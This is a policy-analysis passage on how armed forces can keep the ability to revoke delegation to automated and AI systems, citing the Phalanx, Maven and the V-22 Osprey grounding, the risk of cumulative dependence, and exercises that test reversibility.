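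Most current delegation is narrow, and people can revoke it. A crew can switch the Phalanx off automatic, and an officer can reject a target that Maven recommends. Armed forces also regularly withdraw faulty equipment. After a fatal crash off Japan in November 2023, the US military grounded its V-22 Osprey aircraft for about three months. It could do so partly because it had other aircraft and was not fighting a major war, but the decision shows that armed forces will sometimes stop using a useful system for safety.

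Chin and colleagues stress that people often regain control once they fix the underlying fault, as a driver whose lorry skids may slow down and still arrive safely. But they point out that small losses can add up. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Similarly, an army could manage without AI for any one of targeting, supply or communications, yet be unable to fight if it lost all three. Reviewers who approve each system separately because the army could switch it off might miss this danger.

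*Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* accepts that forces must risk automation where speed is critical, but recommends keeping older stand-alone equipment, teaching people to navigate and communicate without computer aids, and practising command with degraded communications. These measures cost money and may never prove useful, but they would reduce S, the harm from slowing down alone, which would let a commander act on weaker evidence of a fault.

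An army could test its ability to undo the delegation by switching off its planning software without warning during an exercise and timing how long the staff took to produce a workable plan. If the time grew from six hours one year to three days the next, the army would know it was becoming dependent on the software. The Pentagon reviews the budgets of exercises that make little use of AI, which would discourage this kind of test.
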